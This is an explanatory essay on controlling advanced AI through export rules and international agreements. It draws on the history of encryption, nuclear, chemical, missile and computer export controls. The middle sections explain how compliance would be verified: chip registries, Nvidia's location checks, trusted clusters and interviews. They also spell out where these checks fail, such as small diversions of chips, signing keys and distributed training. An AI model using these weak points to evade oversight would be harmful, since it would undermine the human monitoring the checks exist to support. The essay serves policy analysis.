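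The dispute depends partly on what it means to "release" technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who receives an answer never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival might copy much of the model's ability by distillation, which requires only answers. But American rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, every answer would not become a release just because someone could laboriously copy the model from its answers.

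The order showed that a government can cut off a hosted model within hours, which nobody can do to a model that people have already downloaded. This is an advantage of keeping weights closed, but it also makes foreign customers nervous. French President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that the United States would harm its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In the same month, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone who had lost access to Fable could download. American government evaluators called it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

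### Foreign colleagues and travelling researchers

Under American law, an export can also take place within the United States. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there is a *deemed export* to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa reads controlled source code in California, that counts as exporting the code to China. The rule does not apply to engineers with American permanent residence.

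Other rules restrict what people may teach, study or do for a foreign employer. Britain requires many foreign students and researchers to get a certificate before they work on sensitive subjects. The American chip rules of October 2022 require American citizens and residents to have a licence before they support advanced chip production in China, and the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

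Such limits can drive away the people whose knowledge a government wants to keep. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, and prevented him from leaving for five years. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. Foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the American AI workforce, and an AI laboratory that excludes them from its best projects might lose them to a competitor abroad.

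Defenders answer that employers can protect technology without excluding anyone by nationality. Universities and defence companies already use *technology control plans*, which combine staff screening, access limits, training and records of who has seen what. Just Security recommends them for AI laboratories, whose internal models may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. These plans can reduce accidental transfers and make theft easier to trace, but employees who move to another country will still know the training methods they learned.

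### Publication and forbidden research

Export rules usually exempt basic research, but the boundary is not always clear. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing a paper on how bird flu could become transmissible through the air between ferrets. Fouchier considered the work basic research and applied under protest, and he received the licence. A court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the principle. Scientists objected that officials could now decide what a journal may print, and that colleagues needed the findings to recognise dangerous strains in nature. The government's defenders could point out that a method for making a virus more contagious stays available to everyone once it is published.

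Proposals for an outright ban would go much further than export law. Export rules depend on who receives information and generally exempt published science, whereas MIRI's draft would prohibit some research wherever it takes place, published or not. The draft's supporters describe the restrictions as narrow; according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they would cover only work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

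That description captures the purpose of the restrictions but may understate their scope. A method that halves the cost of training a language model might do the same for a model that predicts protein shapes. A mathematician working on optimisation may not know which use will come first, and might avoid the subject rather than ask a treaty body for permission. Supporters would answer that if superintelligence could kill everyone, losing some useful mathematics is minor by comparison.

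Courts have occasionally accepted censorship of technical information when the feared harm was extreme. In 1979 an American judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author said he had used only public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar material. A ban on AI research would face the same problem whenever a banned idea appeared in a country outside the agreement.

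### Encryption and intrusion software

Governments have tried to control widely used software before. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, partly because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. American companies could generally sell abroad only versions with short keys, often of 40 bits, which allow about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. The rule was aimed at foreign armies and spies, but it also left ordinary people abroad with weak protection when they shopped or banked online.

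The controls also affected scholars. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption method with its source code, and the government told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and two courts agreed that source code is speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The appeal court later withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before there was a final ruling. Under the controls, people could freely send a printed book of source code abroad, but not the same code on a disk.

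The Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the ordinary dual-use list in 1996 and dropped most remaining restrictions in January 2000. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes the judgement that there was "little evidence that [the controls] were actually achieving their stated goals". Their effects still weakened security in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

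Bernstein's argument would help a researcher who publishes an AI algorithm more than a company that exports weights. Programmers can read source code to learn how something works, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way, so a court might treat weights as a machine part rather than as speech. No court has settled this. A government can reduce the conflict with free speech by exempting everything already published, as the 2025 rule on weights did, but it then gives up control over open models.

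The closest precedent for AI that finds software flaws is the Wassenaar entry on *intrusion software*, which members agreed in December 2013. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The entry defined intrusion software as programs that evade a computer's defences to extract data or change how another program runs. It covered the tools for creating, delivering or controlling those programs and the technology for developing them, but not the programs themselves.

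Security researchers do much the same things to protect people. Someone who discovers a flaw often writes a short program to prove it exists and emails it to the software's maker, possibly in another country. Under a broad reading of the entry, that email could need a licence, and so could an urgent exchange between companies under attack. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where participants reveal flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, because it could not be sure of complying with the new rules.

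BIS proposed an American version in May 2015, met fierce criticism and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017, four years after adopting the original text, the members exempted the disclosure of flaws and the response to cyberattacks. The United States, the largest software-producing country, adopted its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original text.

The Fable order raised the same difficulty, because defenders routinely ask models to find and fix flaws in programs, and doing so is also useful to attackers. Commerce lifted the order after eighteen days. It could act that quickly because it did not need any other government's consent.

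## Can compliance be checked?

American officials could check whether Anthropic had obeyed the Fable order because the company is subject to American law. Parties to an international agreement would have to check companies, laboratories and armed forces in states they distrust. To check a limit on training computation, their inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what people run on them. For a limit on what models can do, they would need to test the models and confirm that the tested versions are the ones in use. For a limit on research, they would need to examine papers, projects and the work of individual scientists.

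In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four co-authors break the task of checking large-scale AI into four questions:

- Did the operator really do the computing that it declared?
- Do the declared models, data and code comply with the rule?
- Did anyone use a declared data centre for undeclared work?
- Are there any undeclared clusters?

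A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice, so the overall chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four. If inspectors would catch three kinds of violation 95 percent of the time and the fourth only 30 percent of the time, a careful cheat faces a risk of about 30 percent. Inspectors can raise the lowest figure by applying several independent methods to the same question. Three methods that each have a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation will together detect it with a probability of:

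1 − (1 − 0.5)^3 = 87.5 percent

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sets of methods for checking compliance, three technical and three relying on people. They think states could eventually trust a system that uses these methods, but in 2025 many of the technical ones still needed development and testing against determined attack.

These methods are meant for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. At half their peak speed, 2,000 H100s do about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, which is five times the largest training run that MIRI's draft would allow. Enforcing that draft would therefore require detecting smaller training runs than most of these methods are designed to detect.

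### From the chip factory to the data centre

The table is ordered by stage, from the hardware's production to its use. The estimates in years come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI completed in November 2024. They call the estimates rough.

| Check | What inspectors would learn | State of development |
|---|---|---|
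| Production records | How many advanced chips exist | Manufacturers keep records; international access is a proposal |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Proposal; under a year to set up |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | In commercial use; two to four years to prepare for a treaty |
| Site inspection | Whether the registered chips are there | In use for export controls; under a year to prepare for a treaty |
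| Re-running declared work | Whether the declared computing took place | Proposal; needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Whether a group could join a large training run | Proposal that could use existing equipment |
| Monitoring devices beside the chips | What the chips are doing | Early research; under two years to design and test one version |
| Security features inside the chips | What the chips are doing, in the most detail | Limited versions exist; three to five years for secure ones |

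Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips made there, audit stocks and track the chips to their buyers. Finding the millions of chips already sold would be harder, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, governments would search for these chips using mandatory reports, intelligence, data on electricity use and tips from whistleblowers.

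Once a registry exists, inspectors can check a random sample. If m chips are missing from a data centre that should hold N, and inspectors look for n of them, the chance that they notice nothing is about:

(1 − n/N)^m

Random checks work well for detecting large diversions of chips but poorly for small ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. If only 16 are missing, the number anyone may keep without monitoring under MIRI's draft, inspectors need about 17,000 checks for the same chance.

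Between visits, cameras and gate controls could show whether anyone moves chips in or out. Scher and Thiergart suggest housing chips in fewer places to make this easier, while letting owners keep the right to use them. They are less confident about searches for secret data centres, which they expect to work mainly for sites with more than about 50,000 chips. Satellites can spot construction, but the images rarely show whether a building will hold AI chips.

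### Nvidia's location tool

A server can check a chip's location remotely by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away along the cable. Servers in several places can narrow down the area. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that the server knows which chip answered, and the check is only as reliable as the protection of that key.

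On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", as quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. Earlier that month, the requirement reportedly applied only to cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

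Customers install the software on their own servers, and it sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says its newer chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, also sign a record of their configuration. Nvidia's service compares the record with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Owners of older chips such as the H100 and H200 can use the software but not this check.

The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported, while Nvidia's tool was still in development, that it inferred a chip's location from signal delays. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* quoted an Nvidia official as saying it was about as accurate as other internet-based location services. That is probably accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from northern China, but not Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the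 strait.

 

Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits or when the requirement starts, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has announced no penalties.

A chip that passes every check is probably genuine and roughly where the customer says it is, but BIS does not learn who rents it or what they compute. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

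The audits also serve only one government. A Chinese inspector who wanted to check American data centres this way would have to trust an American company's chips and servers, and the audits would not help an American inspector check chips made by Huawei.

Even the American government may not accept a seller's word about where its chips are. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, diverted some to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one", and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. But the Wall Street Journal, cited by Teleamazonas, reported that about $12 billion of processors reached China through Megaspeed between March 2024 and June 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be 400,000 chips, far above CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 for all smuggling in 2024.

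### Telling training from ordinary use

A chip in the right place may still be used in a forbidden training run. To rule this out, inspectors could ask operators to declare each computing job, then re-run random parts of it on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors add up the chip-hours the declared jobs used and check whether the chip-hours left unexplained are enough for a violation.

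At half its peak speed, one H100 needs about 556,000 hours to do 10^24 FLOP. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92 percent of those hours to rule out a run of that size. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99 percent. Power meters and other external sensors could help inspectors estimate how much work the chips did, but Baker and colleagues expect a margin of error and consider such sensors most suitable where a small amount of undeclared computing would be tolerable.

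Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler method that doesn't require access to anyone's code. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates, which can be about as large as the model, whereas answers to users are short. If a group produces 100,000 fragments of text a second, at four bytes each, a connection just fast enough for that text would need about a month to carry a one-terabyte update, and a training run requires many thousands of updates. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras. However, the limits would also prevent services that send images or video, and better methods of distributed training could make the limits less effective.

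Security features inside the chips could allow the most precise checks, for example by signing a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. Researchers have built a limited version of such a feature. But chip companies have a mixed record on hardware security, and they usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip. Replacing 4 million flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices would avoid some of these problems, because engineers could design them for security and attach them to existing chips. In 2024 one fund granted $4.1 million for research on such devices.

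Researchers disagree about how long such checks would remain useful. Baker and colleagues doubt that states can enforce a fixed limit indefinitely as chips and algorithms improve. They would use verification mainly to understand the newest AI abilities before they spread, so that others have time to prepare defences. MIRI wants a halt that can last for decades, so it would also restrict research.

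### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

The evidence that would reassure a rival is often what a government most wants to hide. A full record of a data centre's work could include model weights, training methods, personal data and military projects. Even a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, although Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

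One proposed solution is a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers in a guarded room. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, so it knows that the tests work as intended. The inspected side sends in its models and records, guards the room, and controls everything that leaves it. The computers run the agreed tests and output only a yes or a no for each. A thousand answers can reveal at most a thousand bits, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10^12 bits. A single answer could still be sensitive, for example if it showed that a model had trained on submarine recordings, so the parties would have to agree on what inspectors may ask.

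An inspected state that sees the exact tests in advance can prepare for them, but one that doesn't may worry about what they will extract. The software could limit this risk by letting a test query a model but not read its weights. Human inspectors can follow up on a suspicious result, which fixed tests can't, but they remember what they see. Baker and colleagues cite Harack and others on physically isolating volunteer inspectors. The parties could erase an AI inspector's memory afterwards, but both would first have to trust the AI.

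Each side might also suspect the other of hiding something in the monitoring equipment. To address this, the two sides could develop it jointly, publish the design and take apart random samples. Until such equipment exists, inspectors would need more physical access. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for technology, so an early agreement is feasible if governments accept intrusive inspections. A government that sees AI as central to its military power may refuse them, but if it waits for less intrusive methods, AI will keep advancing in the meantime.

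Some proposed devices would enforce the rules as well as check them. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, so whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, or letting inspectors see the licences but not refuse them.

### Models and weapons that can change

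To check a capability limit, inspectors need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. They can compare digital fingerprints computed from each model's weights, because altering the weights changes the fingerprint. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, using chip security features. Such features can help show which model produced a result, but the score still depends on the test conditions.

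Inspectors can easily test public products, but they learn nothing from this about models that a company or government keeps for itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrates on unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised deployment to future research. Running a finished model may take only a few chips, so counting chips is less useful for detecting unauthorised deployment. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one secure data centre and monitoring it closely, which is impossible for models that anyone can download.

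Weapons are harder to check. Two drones could have the same camera, processor and explosive charge, but only one might need an operator to approve each target. The difference may be a few lines of code, so an inspector who took both apart would find identical parts. Inspectors could read the software and record its digital fingerprint, but the owner might install an update the next day. The inspectors would then have to check every weapon again or approve each update. Armed forces need to update their software quickly in war, and few would let a rival read code that might show how to defeat the weapon.

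Monitoring large data centres would not be enough to verify limits on autonomous weapons, because narrow military applications may need little computing. Watching the weapons in combat would not be enough either, because a strike can look the same whether or not a person approved it. Armies could keep secure records of who authorised each attack for their own commanders and courts to use, but a rival would have to trust that the records were complete. The CCW's definition covers any weapon that can select and engage targets alone, so inspectors would not have to catch one doing it, but they would still have to find that capability in the software.

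### Finding forbidden research

Inspectors can read published papers, and they may already be monitoring the chips that large experiments need. But smaller projects leave little physical evidence, so MIRI's draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and other sources to enforce its research limits.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip production, and that governments could start tracking their work within a year. Inspectors could interview these experts about an agreed list of subjects and look for contradictions. It is unclear how often this would expose a lie. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because they could be abused.

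Whistleblower programmes would give employees a confidential way to report violations. Baker and colleagues propose showing employees some of their employer's declarations, so that they can recognise false ones, and arranging regular meetings with inspectors in person. Large projects offer the best chance of a report. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, for example, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of n people independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is:

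1 − 0.99^n

If each person working on a secret AI project independently had a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 94 percent for 287 people but only about 10 percent for ten. Colleagues influence each other, and a government can punish those who talk, so the real chances may be lower. The chances may also fall as AI takes over more of the research and projects need fewer people.

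Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation. Smaller states might rely on the United States and China to watch each other. But an agency may withhold its evidence to protect a source, which makes it hard for other parties to judge an accusation. For uncertain cases, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely or demand a temporary pause at the suspected site, and impose partial penalties only if doubts remain.

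## What do nuclear, chemical and missile regimes show about combining the routes?

For decades, governments have paired rules against certain weapons with controls on the materials and equipment for making them. A ban gives customs officers a reason to stop a suspicious purchase, and the controls make the ban slower and more expensive to break. The main regimes combine bans and controls differently.

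| Weapons | Rule on the weapon | Export controls on inputs | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Ban for every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention | Australia Group | Yes, including private plants |
| Nuclear | Ban for every party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty except five | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes, of nuclear material in states without the weapons |
| Missiles | No general ban | Missile Technology Control Regime | None |
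| Biological | Ban for every party to the Biological Weapons Convention | Australia Group | None |

### Chemicals and the purpose test

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore store chlorine, but an army may not use it as a weapon. In 2023 international investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

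Because the ban does not depend on a list, it also covers chemicals that nobody has made yet. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers at a small American drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted would be far more toxic. No official could have listed all these molecules in advance, but making any of them as a weapon would be illegal.

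Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the convention uses three lists of chemicals to guide inspections. The strictest covers chemicals such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The second includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. The third includes phosgene, which killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Companies that produce more than certain amounts report what they make, and inspectors visit some of their plants.

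Export controls apply earlier, when a state buys what it needs. During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq made poison gas largely from ingredients that Western companies had sold it. Supplier states responded in 1985 by forming the Australia Group, whose members require licenses to export these ingredients and equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors. If one member has refused a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving essentially the same one. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement has no rule against undercutting another member's refusal in this way. A buyer refused by one country can therefore try another.

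Some developing countries object that Australia Group members restrict trade even with states that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted inspections. Members reply that they refuse few sales, and that requiring export licences helps them keep their promise not to assist anyone's chemical weapons programme.

Lamberth and Scharre count the Chemical Weapons Convention among the most effective arms control agreements, although some parties have violated it. By July 2023 its parties had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons are a harder problem. To look for them, any party may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's Executive Council can stop it. No party has ever demanded one, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and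 might provoke a demand in return. MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence has a much weaker inspection power, since either the United States or China could block an inspection.

### Nuclear material and its suppliers

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons, and all other parties promise not to acquire them. In return, the others get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament.

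The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep the promise by accounting for their nuclear material. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. If that much ready-to-use material goes missing, inspectors aim to notice within about a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon within weeks.

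In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing to sell listed items, such as reactors, only to buyers that accept inspections. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. Much of the programme's equipment was dual-use and not on the suppliers' list. The group added a dual-use list in 1992, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. Inspectors can also use export records to compare what a country has bought with what it has declared.

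Both the treaty and the export controls have had gaps. From the 1980s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and his network ordered parts from countries outside the supplier group, such as Malaysia. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, from the requirement to open all its nuclear sites to inspection. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider such favours a persistent weakness of non-proliferation, because the powerful states that enforce it also want to help friendly states.

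### Missile exports without a missile ban

Seven industrial states began the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Its members apply their strictest export rules to complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A simple nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kilograms, and a range of 300 kilometres is enough to matter even in a small region. An annex also lists engines, guidance systems, propellants and the machines for making them. Members may export most of these items after reviewing each case.

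The limits depend on what a missile could do, whatever its maker advertises. A missile that carries 700 kilograms for 250 kilometres may exceed them, because it will fly farther with a lighter load. Engineers can calculate the added range from the missile's weight, fuel and engine. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much better an AI model will perform with new software around it, so a capability limit for AI would need far more testing.

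The regime has slowed some programmes. Argentina, for instance, gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s under American pressure. But North Korea never joined and sold missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan. Those sales broke no general treaty, because none bans owning or selling missiles. A state that can build missiles from its own parts is also free to do so.

Members can also reinterpret limits that become inconvenient. The 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre limits covered large, slow drones, and American manufacturers complained of losing sales to China, which is not a member. In 2020 the United States began treating drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour under the more lenient rules.

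### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also uses a purpose test. It bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly built up a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military origin only in 1992. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would probably miss cheating and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence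 laboratories.

The Australia Group's controls on pathogens and equipment cannot fill this gap. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or grow anthrax, and someone with a tiny sample of a microbe can grow more. Model weights are similarly hard to control, because a thief needs only one copy.

### Computer limits that kept rising

The closest precedent for limits on AI chips is the American limit on exports of fast computers. From the early 1990s, officials measured the speed of these computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the speed above which exporting a computer to countries such as China and Russia required a licence. The figures up to 2002 come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the later ones come from the government's rules.

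| Date | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) |
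| September 2016 | 12.5 weighted teraflops, up from 8 |
| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, doubling about once a year. Officials raised it because ordinary machines kept reaching it. In 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule. The 2002 increase put a popular server with 32 Itanium processors under the limit. In 2023 large commercial servers were again close to the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that Wassenaar members chose a limit of 70 to allow for a few years' growth.

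Buyers could also combine weaker machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an audit for Congress, called the system ineffective because people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single computer, from parts that needed no licence. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory said such clusters were harder to operate than to build, since staff had to do by hand much of the work that a supercomputer's software would handle. Today's chip controls partly close this gap with rules on weaker chips and rented computing power.

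The unit of measurement became obsolete as well. MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could do quickly for sound and video, so it exaggerated how useful those processors were for science. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with a measure that counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

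weighted teraflops = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × S

Here V is the speed of any vector processors, which are common in specialised supercomputers, and S is the speed of all other processors, both in trillions of operations per second. Under the limit of 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a machine with ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion without one.

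This formula suited scientific simulations, but it leaves out calculations on low-precision numbers, which make up most of an AI chip's work. The AI chip controls therefore use total processing performance, which includes those calculations. A unit written into an AI treaty could likewise stop measuring what concerns the negotiators.

Export controls on computers also ran into familiar enforcement problems. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules and installed them at its nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov. After two years of negotiations, it agreed to move them to a commercial centre in the same town. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong reportedly sold a Sun computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and the United States got it back that year. By January 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers, some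 on machines that no longer needed a licence.

Raising the limit so often could still serve a government that mainly wanted to keep foreign armies behind its own, since it could relax controls on older machines while restricting the newest. But the computing power needed for a particular weapon does not rise just because computers improve. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and by 2006 many experts thought commercially available computers were enough to design nuclear weapons, though advanced computers still helped with smaller and more sophisticated designs.

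A limit meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of AI would have to fall as algorithms improve. The limits on computers only rose, because foreign competitors sold similar machines and American companies wanted to sell theirs. Defenders of chip controls can answer that far fewer companies make the most advanced AI chips, so foreign supply puts less pressure on the limit. But companies still want to sell their chips, as the relaxed rules for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026 show.

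### Non-proliferation, verified limits or monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the history of arms control to compare ways of governing AI that could shift the balance of power. They expect professional norms and national standards to help, but not to withstand military competition. They also examine three kinds of international agreement and the possibility that one country gets far enough ahead to dictate the rules.

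Non-proliferation has the strongest precedent. A few states would keep the technology, agree on norms for its use, prevent its spread and share some of its benefits with everyone else. The great powers find this easier to accept because they keep their advantage. Tracking goods between countries is also less intrusive than monitoring what happens inside them. Cheating matters less too, because one more nuclear-armed state makes little difference when several already exist.

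However, non-proliferation does not stop the states that already have the technology from racing each other. The nuclear arms race became less urgent once both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, because more warheads then brought little advantage. If each improvement in AI continues to bring a large advantage, the leading states will keep taking risks, and restricting everyone else will not be enough.

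Verified limits would restrain the leaders too. Inspectors would have to discover a violation early enough for other states to stop it before it changed the balance of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that technology can always make this possible, especially if hardware and skills are widely dispersed. Inspection software must also be open enough for rivals to trust, but openness can help someone tamper with it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that there is no clear example of major powers agreeing to stop developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

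Their last option is an international monopoly. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the American government, concluded that inspections alone could not prevent a nuclear arms race. It proposed an international authority to control uranium and thorium, including the mines. An AI version would control the most advanced chips and develop the most powerful models itself. Inspectors would look for large clusters outside the monopoly, which is simpler than judging whether each national cluster is being used only for permitted work.

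The 1946 plan failed, and an AI monopoly would raise many of the same fears. A state or group of states might capture the institution and exclude others, and poorer countries might be reluctant to trust it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest placing the monopoly's data centres where any major power could destroy them, so that nobody could use them to dominate the rest. The monopoly would still need worldwide inspections if smaller models could help people make biological weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which option is most feasible.

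The Biological Weapons Convention looks like a counterexample to their claim about major powers, because the superpowers gave up a whole class of weapon. They answer that biological weapons could harm the side using them and that nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts at the time saw a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The Soviet Union evidently valued biological weapons more highly, since it built a large programme after signing. That programme weakens the argument that the weapons were nearly useless, but strengthens the case against relying on a ban without inspections.

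Strategic arms treaties are a better precedent for verification. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia inspected each other's bases and confirmed large reductions. But the treaties limited the number of deployed weapons and let both countries develop new ones. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences that worked poorly, and the United States withdrew in 2002, when such defences had begun to look viable. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is probably the hardest case for Emery-Xu and colleagues, because it eliminated nearly 2,700 American and Soviet missiles. Even then, both countries kept longer-range missiles and missiles launched from ships and aircraft.

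These cases support the claim, but it is hard to imagine a case that would refute it, because whenever states have given up a weapon, a historian can usually find a substitute or argue that the weapon was not very valuable. Also, few technologies have been as important as nuclear weapons. The lack of a precedent is a good reason to expect resistance to a ban on advanced AI, but it does not show that such a ban is impossible.

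### Where AI differs

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most advanced AI and sell it to civilians. The chemical regime is closer to AI in this respect because its inspectors already visit private factories. But a chemical company loses little by not making sarin, whereas an AI company's most capable model may be its main product. Emery-Xu and colleagues see one advantage in private development because courts and regulators can punish companies more easily than they can punish states. That advantage may shrink if governments take over more of the work.

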